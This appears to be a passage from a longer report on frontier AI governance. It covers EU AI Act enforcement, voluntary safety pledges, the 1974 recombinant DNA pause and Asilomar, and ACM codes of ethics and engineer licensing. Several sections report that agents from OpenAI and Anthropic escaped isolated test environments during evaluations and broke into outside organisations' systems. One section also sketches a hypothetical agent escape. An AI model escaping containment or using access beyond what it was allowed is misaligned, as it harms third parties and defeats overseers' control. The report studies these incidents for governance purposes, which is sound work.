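The AI Office has since opened a secure inbox for reporting violations of the AI Act. Employees and contractors can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anonymity helps less when few people know about a problem. If only three engineers saw a test result, for example, their managers may guess who reported it.

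### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

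OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, links the questions to incidents in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

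Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts testing before release, and the break-ins happened during evaluations. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model that was already on sale in Europe at the time.

As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model or found one in breach of the Act. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this isn't yet evidence of weak enforcement. If a developer's answers to its questions are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

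Staffing may be a bigger constraint than legal power. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. The chairs had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, along with higher pay and faster recruitment. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but they can't replace full-time investigators.

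### Two pledges without a law behind them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence partly overlap with the code, but neither has legal backing.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, define the risks they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They included Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, neither of which signed the code. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Some companies missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

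President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports, but no court can enforce it.

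| | EU code of practice | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote or issued it | Independent chairs, after public drafts | The British and South Korean governments, with the companies | The White House, with the companies |
| Whom it binds | Signatories, though the Act's duties also bind companies that refuse | The companies that signed, by promise only | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by promise only |
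| Who checks | The AI Office | No designated body | Auditors, with a presidential appointee to oversee the scheme |
| What follows a breach | Loss of the easier way to prove compliance, and a fine or market restriction if the company has also broken the Act | Bad publicity | Bad publicity or political pressure |

Meta signed both of these pledges but refused to sign the code, the only one of the three that a regulator can use to judge whether a company has broken the law. This fits Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty, since a vague promise that nobody can enforce carries little legal risk.

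A company can also weaken a voluntary policy when its competitors do less. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them. This is a reasonable response to the collective action problem for a single company, but it makes each company's promise depend on the least careful competitor. Under the code, a signatory that lowered its safeguards would still have to justify the remaining risk to the AI Office.

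### Effects outside Europe

Some of the code's requirements should benefit people in other countries automatically. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so the tests and security measures that a developer adopts for the AI Office will usually apply to the model it sells everywhere. But developers can vary filters and restrictions on use by country, as xAI did with Grok. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with one of its models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

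Evidence that the code has changed conduct abroad is thin. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might shape global expectations of developers, but this was a forecast. California's frontier AI law, adopted later that year, has similar elements. It sets rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection (METR, 2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and is stricter for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The overlap makes it easier for companies to use the same procedures in both places, but it doesn't show that California copied Europe. Several developers had also published safety frameworks before the code existed.

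The code's most distinctive effect is that developers must now give a public authority unredacted frameworks and detailed test results, including for models built in the United States. The chairs urged the AI Office to use this information in international discussions while protecting trade secrets. Because the documents are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether developers have become more careful or have only described their existing practices in more detail.

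In the summer's break-ins, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped isolated test environments and got into other organisations' systems. This is discouraging because both companies had signed the code, which lists such environments among its security measures. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act, so the break-ins show the limits of signing the code but don't show whether enforcement would work. If the Commission establishes that the Act covers such tests, European officials will gain some authority over work inside American laboratories. Otherwise, the code's promises about unreleased models will be almost as voluntary as those made in Seoul.

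## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974, eleven scientists in the United States asked colleagues around the world to put off certain genetic experiments until they understood the hazards better. No law required anyone to comply. The pause ended in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where researchers agreed on precautions for resuming the work. The pause is now the usual precedent for asking AI researchers to restrain themselves.

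### From one experiment to a worldwide request

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, then joined a piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplied, it copied the foreign genes too. The usual host was *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory to the public.

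Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory feared that such genes could get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg had not planned to put them into bacteria, but he stopped the work because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a plasmid with a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the plasmid copied itself and the gene worked. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

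Berg's committee replied with an open letter in the journal *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, David Baltimore and nine others asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where their strain did not already have it
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria

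They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plans to put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines. They called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

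Several signatories did this kind of work, so the limit they were asking others to accept also applied to them. Cohen and Boyer signed, and the letter's notes cite unpublished recombinant experiments by Boyer and two other signatories, David Hogness and Ronald Davis.

### Matching precautions to hazards

The conference had 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, the organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. In the final session, participants debated each section and voted on amendments by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead if scientists kept the new organisms contained.

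The main principle of the final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), is that containment should increase with the estimated risk. The participants knew their first estimates would be partly guesswork, so they wanted standards to be strict at the start and revised as evidence came in.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
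|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that seem unlikely to make the host more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Experiments that could produce a significant cause of disease, including most work with animal viruses | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in the room, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
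| High | Experiments that could seriously endanger staff or the public | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too high for now | Work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with toxin genes, or with more than 10 litres of culture that could make a harmful product | Deferral |

The conference's most original idea was to use weakened bacteria, because they would still protect people if a physical barrier failed. At the middle level of biological containment that NIH later defined, on average only one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the lab. A dense culture has roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so about 100 would survive a 10-millilitre spill and about 100,000 would survive a 10-litre spill. Weakened bacteria could therefore add to physical barriers but not replace them, especially in large-scale work.

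NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied to NIH's own laboratories and those it funded (NIH, 1976). Universities set up local biosafety committees, which resemble institutional review boards but deal with dangerous organisms instead of human participants. Other federal agencies then adopted the guidelines. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who received federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Congress considered extending them to private industry but never did, although some states and localities made their own rules. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were small, and NIH revised the guidelines repeatedly.

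### Why the pause held

The National Library of Medicine calls the pause "universally observed", which can only mean that no breach is known, because nobody inspected laboratories and the letter contained no procedure for detecting breaches. Historians and participants usually attribute the compliance to some mix of five conditions. There is better evidence that these conditions existed than that they caused the compliance.

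| Condition | What is documented | What is later interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | The letter refers to "several groups" planning such work, without a count | That a small circle of colleagues could restrain one another |
| Shared funders | NIH paid for the vast majority of the projects and could withhold money under the 1976 guidelines | That concern about grants kept scientists in line in 1974, when NIH had no such guidelines |
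| Physical containment | The 1975 statement made it a condition for resuming work | That scientists agreed to stop because they expected a safe way to restart |
| A narrow list | The letter names two types of experiment | That a wider list would have met more resistance |
| A short period | The pause lasted seven months, and the letter had asked for a meeting early in 1975 | That a longer pause would have broken down |

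Some evidence supports the last of these interpretations. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter, but by the conference he wanted everyone to get on with their experiments. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Watson heckled a discussion of the risks by shouting that nobody could measure them. If a signatory had lost patience after seven months, other scientists probably had too.

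Fear of regulation also helped the scientists reach agreement at Asilomar. Lawyers at the meeting warned that less well-informed people would step in if the scientists did not take the lead, according to Michigan Public (2025). Cobb, a historian of genetics, thinks participants accepted the new rules because they expected federal regulation to be harsher.

### What the organisers left out

Berg's committee invited mainly scientists who did the research or could assess its dangers. Public interest groups took no part, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*. Berg later observed that the participants acknowledged the dangers of other people's experiments but not of their own, as Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports.

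Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy lies less in its rules than in letting scientists govern themselves. Critics say this approach leaves the public and governments to react to choices that experts have already made. That criticism fits the conference better than the NIH guidelines that followed. The conference had a session on ethics and law, but its statement contains little about wider social effects beyond a warning that large-scale use of recombinant DNA in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. NIH then spent 16 months debating the guidelines, partly in public meetings, and took advice from consultants in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment.

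Most participants also didn't know how much money was at stake. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in 1974. Berg found out a few weeks before the conference but kept quiet. Cobb writes that he was horrified because the patent would have made the scientists' effort to regulate themselves look like a way of getting rich. It eventually earned the universities and the inventors about $255 million, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises an article by Cobb in *Nature*. This doesn't show that the money influenced the rules, but the people deciding whether to resume the research had good reason to want to know about it.

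The most serious omission was biological weapons. In a letter to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on behalf of the American organisers, Baltimore (1975) said they had been more concerned about the consequences of current research for public health. The usual explanation is that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 seemed to have dealt with biological weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) gives 26 March 1975 as the date the treaty came into effect, a month after the conference. Two months later, Baltimore wrote his letter to ask whether the treaty covered weapons made with recombinant DNA, which he would not have needed to do if the organisers had been sure that it did.

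### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government was already planning to use genetic engineering for weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to sometime between 1969 and 1971, at least two and a half years before Berg's letter. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with influence in the Communist Party, promoted the programme partly to win money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind.

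The programme's existence is well established, because several scientists who worked in it have described it and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Its early history is less certain, because the Soviet documents are still secret and some of the testimony is second-hand. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from the programme, described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov had argued for it, but Pasechnik had never read the document.

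The evidence that the Soviet scientists at Asilomar were involved in the weapons programme is weaker still. Cobb states that they were but offers no evidence in his essay. According to the South Seattle Emerald's summary of his *Nature* article, there were three delegates, and they hid their connection to the programme. A National Library of Medicine photograph caption identifies the head of the delegation as Aleksandr Baev (spelled Bayov in the caption). Zilinskas says that Baev was a colleague of Ovchinnikov at the Soviet Academy of Sciences and that in 1972 Baev helped found the country's first laboratory for the molecular biology and genetics of microorganisms. That links him to Ovchinnikov, the programme's main promoter, but doesn't establish that Baev worked on weapons.

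The criticism of Asilomar doesn't depend on what Baev knew. Scientists who publish their work can hold one another to a promise, at least roughly, because a forbidden experiment will show up in a paper or in gossip, but they can't hold a secret state laboratory to one.

### Two attempts to repeat it for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, invited AI researchers and others to Asilomar. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Two of the principles are that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and should put systems that can improve or copy themselves under strict control. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

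The organizers of the 2017 meeting copied the location and method of the 1975 conference, but they did not ask anyone to halt any work. A biologist in 1974 could check whether the pause covered a planned plasmid, but in 2017 neither an AI company nor anyone else had a comparable way to tell whether the company was cutting corners on safety.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was closer to Paul Berg's 1974 letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. They also wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio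 and Elon Musk.

No leading developer announced such a pause. Sam Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk announced xAI four months after the letter. Some researchers objected that the letter concentrated on hypothetical future systems and neglected the harm existing ones were already doing. Governments took up the subject that year, notably at Bletchley Park, but the release of ChatGPT had already drawn their attention, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. Shared protocols came later through other routes, such as the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice.

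The people who asked for the 1974 pause ran some of the laboratories that would have to observe it. Most of the people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training had no authority over the training they wanted to stop, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

### The fiftieth anniversary

About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss the future of biotechnology. AI was one of the five themes, but they discussed it mainly as a tool for biology. The meeting produced 27 "entreaties", each backed by at least a tenth of those attending, a much lower threshold than the near-unanimity of 1975.

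Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* summarises several safeguards proposed in the entreaty on AI. Companies that make DNA to order should be able to detect dangerous sequences, including new ones designed by AI, and should keep confidential logs of orders. The entreaty also suggests levels of access for biological AI models, based on the biosafety levels that grew out of the 1975 conference. Its drafters warn that these levels would not be enough without other measures, such as checking users' credentials.

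One of the working groups discussed a case that supports this warning. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, had left the known viruses that infect people out of the training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added the missing data and put the altered model online.

### The five conditions in 2026

Frontier AI meets the first condition quite well, because so few companies build the leading models that everyone who would have to agree could fit in one room. But they would have to be people who can commit their companies, because if a worried engineer at OpenAI or DeepSeek stops her own work, the training will go on without her.

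Frontier AI developers have no shared funder comparable to NIH. They get most of their money from investors and customers, who usually want new models sooner. The nearest substitutes are the few suppliers of advanced chips, the large cloud companies and the regulators of big markets. The United States already uses access to chips to restrain China, and the European Union can restrict a model's access to its market. Neither can restrain every developer, and the chip and cloud companies earn money from the training they would have to refuse.

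Containment is the condition that AI meets least well. The idea of matching precautions to hazards has carried over. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on biosafety levels, and the EU's code requires developers to link levels of capability to safeguards. But agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of isolated test environments in 2026, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it elsewhere. AI also has no good equivalent of the weakened bacterium. Biologists could weaken *E. coli* without spoiling the experiment because they were interested in the genes it carried, whereas a frontier model's dangerous abilities are often the ones its developer wants to sell.

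The 2023 letter's request was narrow in that it left out most AI research, but it was harder to apply than the 1974 list because nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be before training it. Regulators now use the amount of computation as a substitute for capability, but better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount. The request also covered the leading companies' main product, whereas most biologists who put off an experiment in 1974 had other research to do.

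A six-month pause in AI development would last about as long as the 1974 pause, but competitors could use it to catch up. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in 2026. If only the makers of closed models paused, makers of open-weight models could close most of that gap, unless they slowed down without new closed models to copy. Six months might also be too short to learn what is needed. At Asilomar, the biologists already had a practical plan for safer bacteria, whereas the UN's scientific panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.

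An AI agreement modeled more closely on Berg's letter would name particular experiments. Developers could agree, for instance, not to test hacking agents on any machine that could reach the internet until outside engineers had checked the machine's isolation. They would lose little by waiting and would know exactly what they had agreed not to do.

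## Codes of ethics for computing professionals

In 1974, a small group of biologists agreed to pause two types of experiment temporarily. A professional code of ethics applies to far more people, covers all of their work and has no end date. Professional associations have traditionally used such codes to establish their status or to convince the public that they deserve to regulate themselves, as Anderson, Johnson and colleagues explain in an article on an earlier computing code.

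The most prominent code for computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international professional society. ACM adopted a code in 1972 and the current version in June 2018, the first revision since 1992. Some machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS, also have codes, but those are mainly for people who submit or review papers.

### What the ACM code requires

ACM (2018) makes the public good the primary consideration in all computing work. Under the code, professionals who notice signs of a risk that might cause harm have a duty to report it. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", but only after a careful assessment, because a misguided report can also do harm. Professionals must normally keep their employer's secrets, but they may give the appropriate authorities evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's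 rules or the code.

The code requires "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Taken literally, this rule applies to every frontier model, but the code doesn't specify how often to reassess a system or which tests to use.

Under the ACM code of ethics, a professional's own ethical judgment should be the "final guide" in deciding whether to accept an assignment. This gives an engineer a reason to refuse work, but it doesn't stop her employer from dismissing her, because the employer has not agreed to the code. ACM forbids its members to retaliate against anyone who reports a breach in good faith, but this protects her only if the manager who punishes her is also a member.

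### Complaints and penalties

The ACM code addresses all computing professionals, but only people who join ACM or one of its special interest groups commit themselves to it. An engineer can work for a frontier AI developer without joining. ACM had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*.

Under the procedure ACM used in 2022, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged breach. The chair of the ethics committee could dismiss it, offer the member a remedy or start an inquiry. If the chair found a breach and the member rejected the proposed penalty, the case went to ACM's governing council or a panel of three council members. The council had to decide whether a breach was more likely than not, and any finding needed votes from three-quarters of all its members. Members could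 appeal to the president, though a separate ACM committee now hears appeals.

Possible penalties include a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or publications, suspension and expulsion, which is the most severe. An expelled member can still work as a programmer.

ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, reported in 2023 that the society received 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code of ethics. Of these, 2 to 5 were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate, which is at most one case a year for every 20,000 members. The low number could mean that members behave well, or that few people think of complaining to ACM about problems at work.

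In June 2021 ACM's council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Li gave a graduate student the names and scores of the reviewers of the student's paper. He also had the student draft favourable comments for reviewers to post, and he pushed for publication after the student warned that the results might be wrong or falsified. ACM banned Li from publishing with it until 2036. The ban was a serious penalty for an academic, but it would matter much less to an engineer whose company keeps her work secret.

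ACM normally keeps proceedings confidential but made an exception by publicising the case. When it considered disclosing more about serious breaches, its lawyers warned of a significant risk of defamation claims.

The Medicare breach shows how hard it would be to use this procedure against a frontier developer. Under the code, professionals should make sure people affected by a data breach hear about it promptly, and OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia. But OpenAI is not an individual member of ACM, so a complaint would have to name someone who is and explain what they did wrong. ACM could also decline the case if another organisation had a greater interest in it or a government was already investigating.

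### The 2018 experiment

ACM intends its code to be a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects those decisions, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

The researchers wrote short scenarios based on posts in an online forum for programmers and on an earlier study of company codes. Nine graduate students tried out 21 of them. The researchers kept 11, giving priority to those the students disagreed on, because people don't need a code to make an easy choice. Topics included reporting problems, collecting user data, intellectual property and honesty to customers. Two scenarios resembled real scandals. Volkswagen had installed software that cut its cars' emissions only during an official test, and an engineer had taken home self-driving car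 code from Waymo before joining its competitor Uber.

The participants were 63 students on a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. They imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 78 of them to read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The other 90 read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions in each scenario or answered "unsure".

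The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in any scenario, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only those students in the code group who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page. These are the numbers who chose the worse action in the two scenarios based on scandals:

| Choice | Students with the code | Students without it | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it |
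|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Take the company's data home on a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The published results label the options in the first scenario only as A and B. But they show that no student who recognised the Volkswagen scandal chose to write the software, and only option A is consistent with that.

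The experiment is good evidence that a short reminder of the code has no large effect on what developers say they would do, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a difference in one scenario would have to be about 27 percentage points for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the scenario about reporting a problem, 71% of the professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the same option, a gap that could be real or due to chance. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics.

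The choices were also hypothetical, so no participant faced a deadline, an angry manager or the loss of a job. People may be more principled in a questionnaire than at work. But a code might be most useful to someone who needs support in an argument with her manager, which the experiment did not test. Reading a code once also can't reproduce the effect of years of teaching or the threat of expulsion.

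McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. They also cite others that found no significant effect, including the 1998 study of business students on which they modelled their own. Emerson Murphy-Hill said it is admirable for ACM to maintain a code, but that the profession now has to find out what does promote ethical behaviour (NC State, 2018).

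In the experiment, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal chose to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students may therefore learn more from real cases than from principles. But the comparison was not randomised, and students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the result needs a proper test.

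Jan Gogoll and five co-authors later criticised codes of ethics through argument instead of an experiment. In an article summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they separate the ethical problems an individual software engineer can handle from those that belong to business ethics. They conclude that codes can barely guide decisions even about the problems an engineer can handle.

### The comparison with medicine

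By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that such principles are unlikely to work as well in AI as in medicine, because AI development lacks common aims, a professional history, proven methods and accountability.

Doctors are supposed to share the aim of putting the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies and their employees owe their main duty to shareholders, so ethical decisions become a competition between interests. This argument is convincing for questions such as how much personal data to collect, where the company gains what the user loses. It is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because developers and their families would suffer too. Structural engineers also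 work for paying clients and have no patients, yet their profession puts public safety first. This suggests that a profession can do without a shared aim if the law makes safety a condition of practice.

Medicine has revised its standards over centuries, often after terrible failures, while AI developers come from many disciplines with different traditions. Mittelstadt considers the ACM's code short, theoretical and lacking in specific advice, though it is not especially new. But medicine's long tradition didn't always protect patients. The American Medical Association's code was 85 years old when the Tuskegee study began in 1932. US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and the study ended only after a newspaper exposed it in 1972. The scandal led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutional review boards,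 and together the scandal and the law did more to protect patients than the age of the code had.

**Proven methods.** Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" mean different things to different people, so agreeing on them settles little. Someone has to turn each principle into a norm and then into a technical requirement, and justify every step. Medicine does this through ethics committees, professional boards and precedents. Since 2019, AI has changed more in this respect than in the others. The EU's code of practice, for example, sets minimum test periods and reporting deadlines. Such methods are specific but not necessarily proven, and the UN's scientific panel found that few users of governance instruments measure their effects. ACM publishes fictional case studies to help members apply its code, but real complaints stay confidential, so members cannot learn from earlier decisions as doctors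 and lawyers can.

**Accountability.** A doctor who practises unethically can lose her licence, but most software engineers don't need one. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore questions who could be held to ethical standards. Mittelstadt finds it unacceptable for the public to have to rely on developers' personal convictions or their companies' fear of bad publicity. Since 2022, the EU has imposed standards on companies, which can pay large fines and have more control over a model than any employee does. This weakens Mittelstadt's point about AI as a whole, but not about individual developers.

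### Many people, each with a part

Even if computing were a strong profession, it would be hard to say who was responsible for a dangerous AI system. Large teams in several countries build these systems, and Mittelstadt points out that no single person may fully understand the result. Problems can rarely be traced to one team member or action.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and damages another company's network. One engineer chose the training data that made it good at hacking. Another designed the rewards that taught it to keep trying after a failure. A third set up the test environment and left one connection open because she thought the agent would be weak. A fourth turned off some of the monitoring because he thought the environment was sealed. The accident would not have happened without all four decisions, but none was obviously wrong given what each person knew.

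Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A code of ethics does little to solve it because it assigns duties to each person separately. All four engineers could follow the ACM code conscientiously and still cause the accident, because the danger came from how their work fitted together and nobody had the job of checking that.

Responsibility is easier to assign when people knowingly take part in wrongdoing. Many people contributed to Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, and some engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. A US court still sentenced one engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison in 2017 for his part in the fraud. After an unintended accident, there may be no knowing wrongdoer to prosecute.

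### Licensed engineers and the missing software exam

When many people contribute to a project, licensed engineering names a responsible person in advance. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must approve and seal the plans for many buildings and public works, and is then answerable for the design even though other people did much of the work.

A programmer expelled from ACM can still take the same job elsewhere, whereas losing a licence can end an engineer's career in work that requires one. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed a change to the rods holding up the walkways that doubled the load on a critical connection, and the engineering firm approved the drawings without the necessary calculations. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers it held responsible.

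American software engineers had their own licensing exam from 2013 to 2019. Ten state licensing boards had supported the idea, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and two bodies from IEEE, the electrical engineers' association, developed the exam with the Texas licensing board.

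NCEES, the council that runs the licensing exams, counted 81 candidates for the software engineering exam over five sittings, an average of about 16 per sitting. Only 19 people registered for April 2018. The council reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it withdrew this one after April 2019.

Candidates first had to pass a general exam on the fundamentals of engineering. According to IEEE-USA InSight, many competent software engineers had not studied the subjects it covered. Most also had little reason to seek a licence, because employers did not require one to write software. ACM had decided in 1999 not to support licensing because it considered it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The low numbers therefore show that few people wanted a voluntary licence, but not whether a compulsory one would have improved safety.

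### What codes are good for

The best argument for codes of ethics is that they are useful even if a quick reading changes no one's mind. Communications of the ACM lists uses of the 1992 code, including teaching students, helping practitioners make decisions, giving the public a standard for judging practitioners and helping with legal issues.

A code gives students a list of duties they can apply to real cases over several years. The result with the Volkswagen scandal suggests that the cases may matter more than the list, but a course can use both.

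A code can also give colleagues shared grounds for refusing a task. An engineer who objects alone may look difficult and is easy to replace. If her colleagues cite the same published principle, her employer will find it harder to dismiss the objection as a personal quirk or to replace her. Staff at AI companies have sometimes refused work together, though not necessarily because of a code. Colleagues must also know the code to cite it, and only 39 of the 105 professionals in the 2018 experiment knew that ACM had one.

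ACM and IEEE-CS have approved a separate code for software engineers, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, as the standard for teaching and practice. Courts can use a code as evidence of what a careful professional would do. However, American courts have mostly declined to treat programmers as professionals who can commit malpractice, so there have been few chances to use the software engineering code that way.

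Codes may have more legal value when an employer dismisses someone for refusing a task. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor refused to continue work on a drug containing saccharin. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that an employer may not dismiss an employee for refusing to violate public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes express such a policy. The doctor lost because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. A broad principle such as "avoid harm" would probably also be too unclear, while a court could more easily apply a rule against testing a hacking agent on an unsealed network.

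### Whether to license AI engineers

A compulsory licence would give professional rules the penalty that ACM's code lacks. It would also strengthen an engineer's refusal, because a manager could not hand the task to someone without a licence. If the law required a licensed engineer's signature before a release, a company would need at least one qualified person willing to risk her career on the system being safe.

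The main objection to licensing AI engineers is that nobody knows what an exam should test. A structural engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold, but AI engineers have no equivalent way to check that a highly autonomous system will stay under control. An exam might test procedures that don't work, and a licence would then give the public false confidence. The field also changes so quickly that much of a syllabus could be out of date before the first candidates sat the exam.

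Most American states exempt engineers from licensing if they work for a manufacturer on its own products, and a similar exemption would cover much of the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. A state that removed such an exemption could lose the work to another state or country. Licensing everyone who modifies a model would also burden students, small companies and volunteers, and large developers could afford the cost more easily than smaller competitors.

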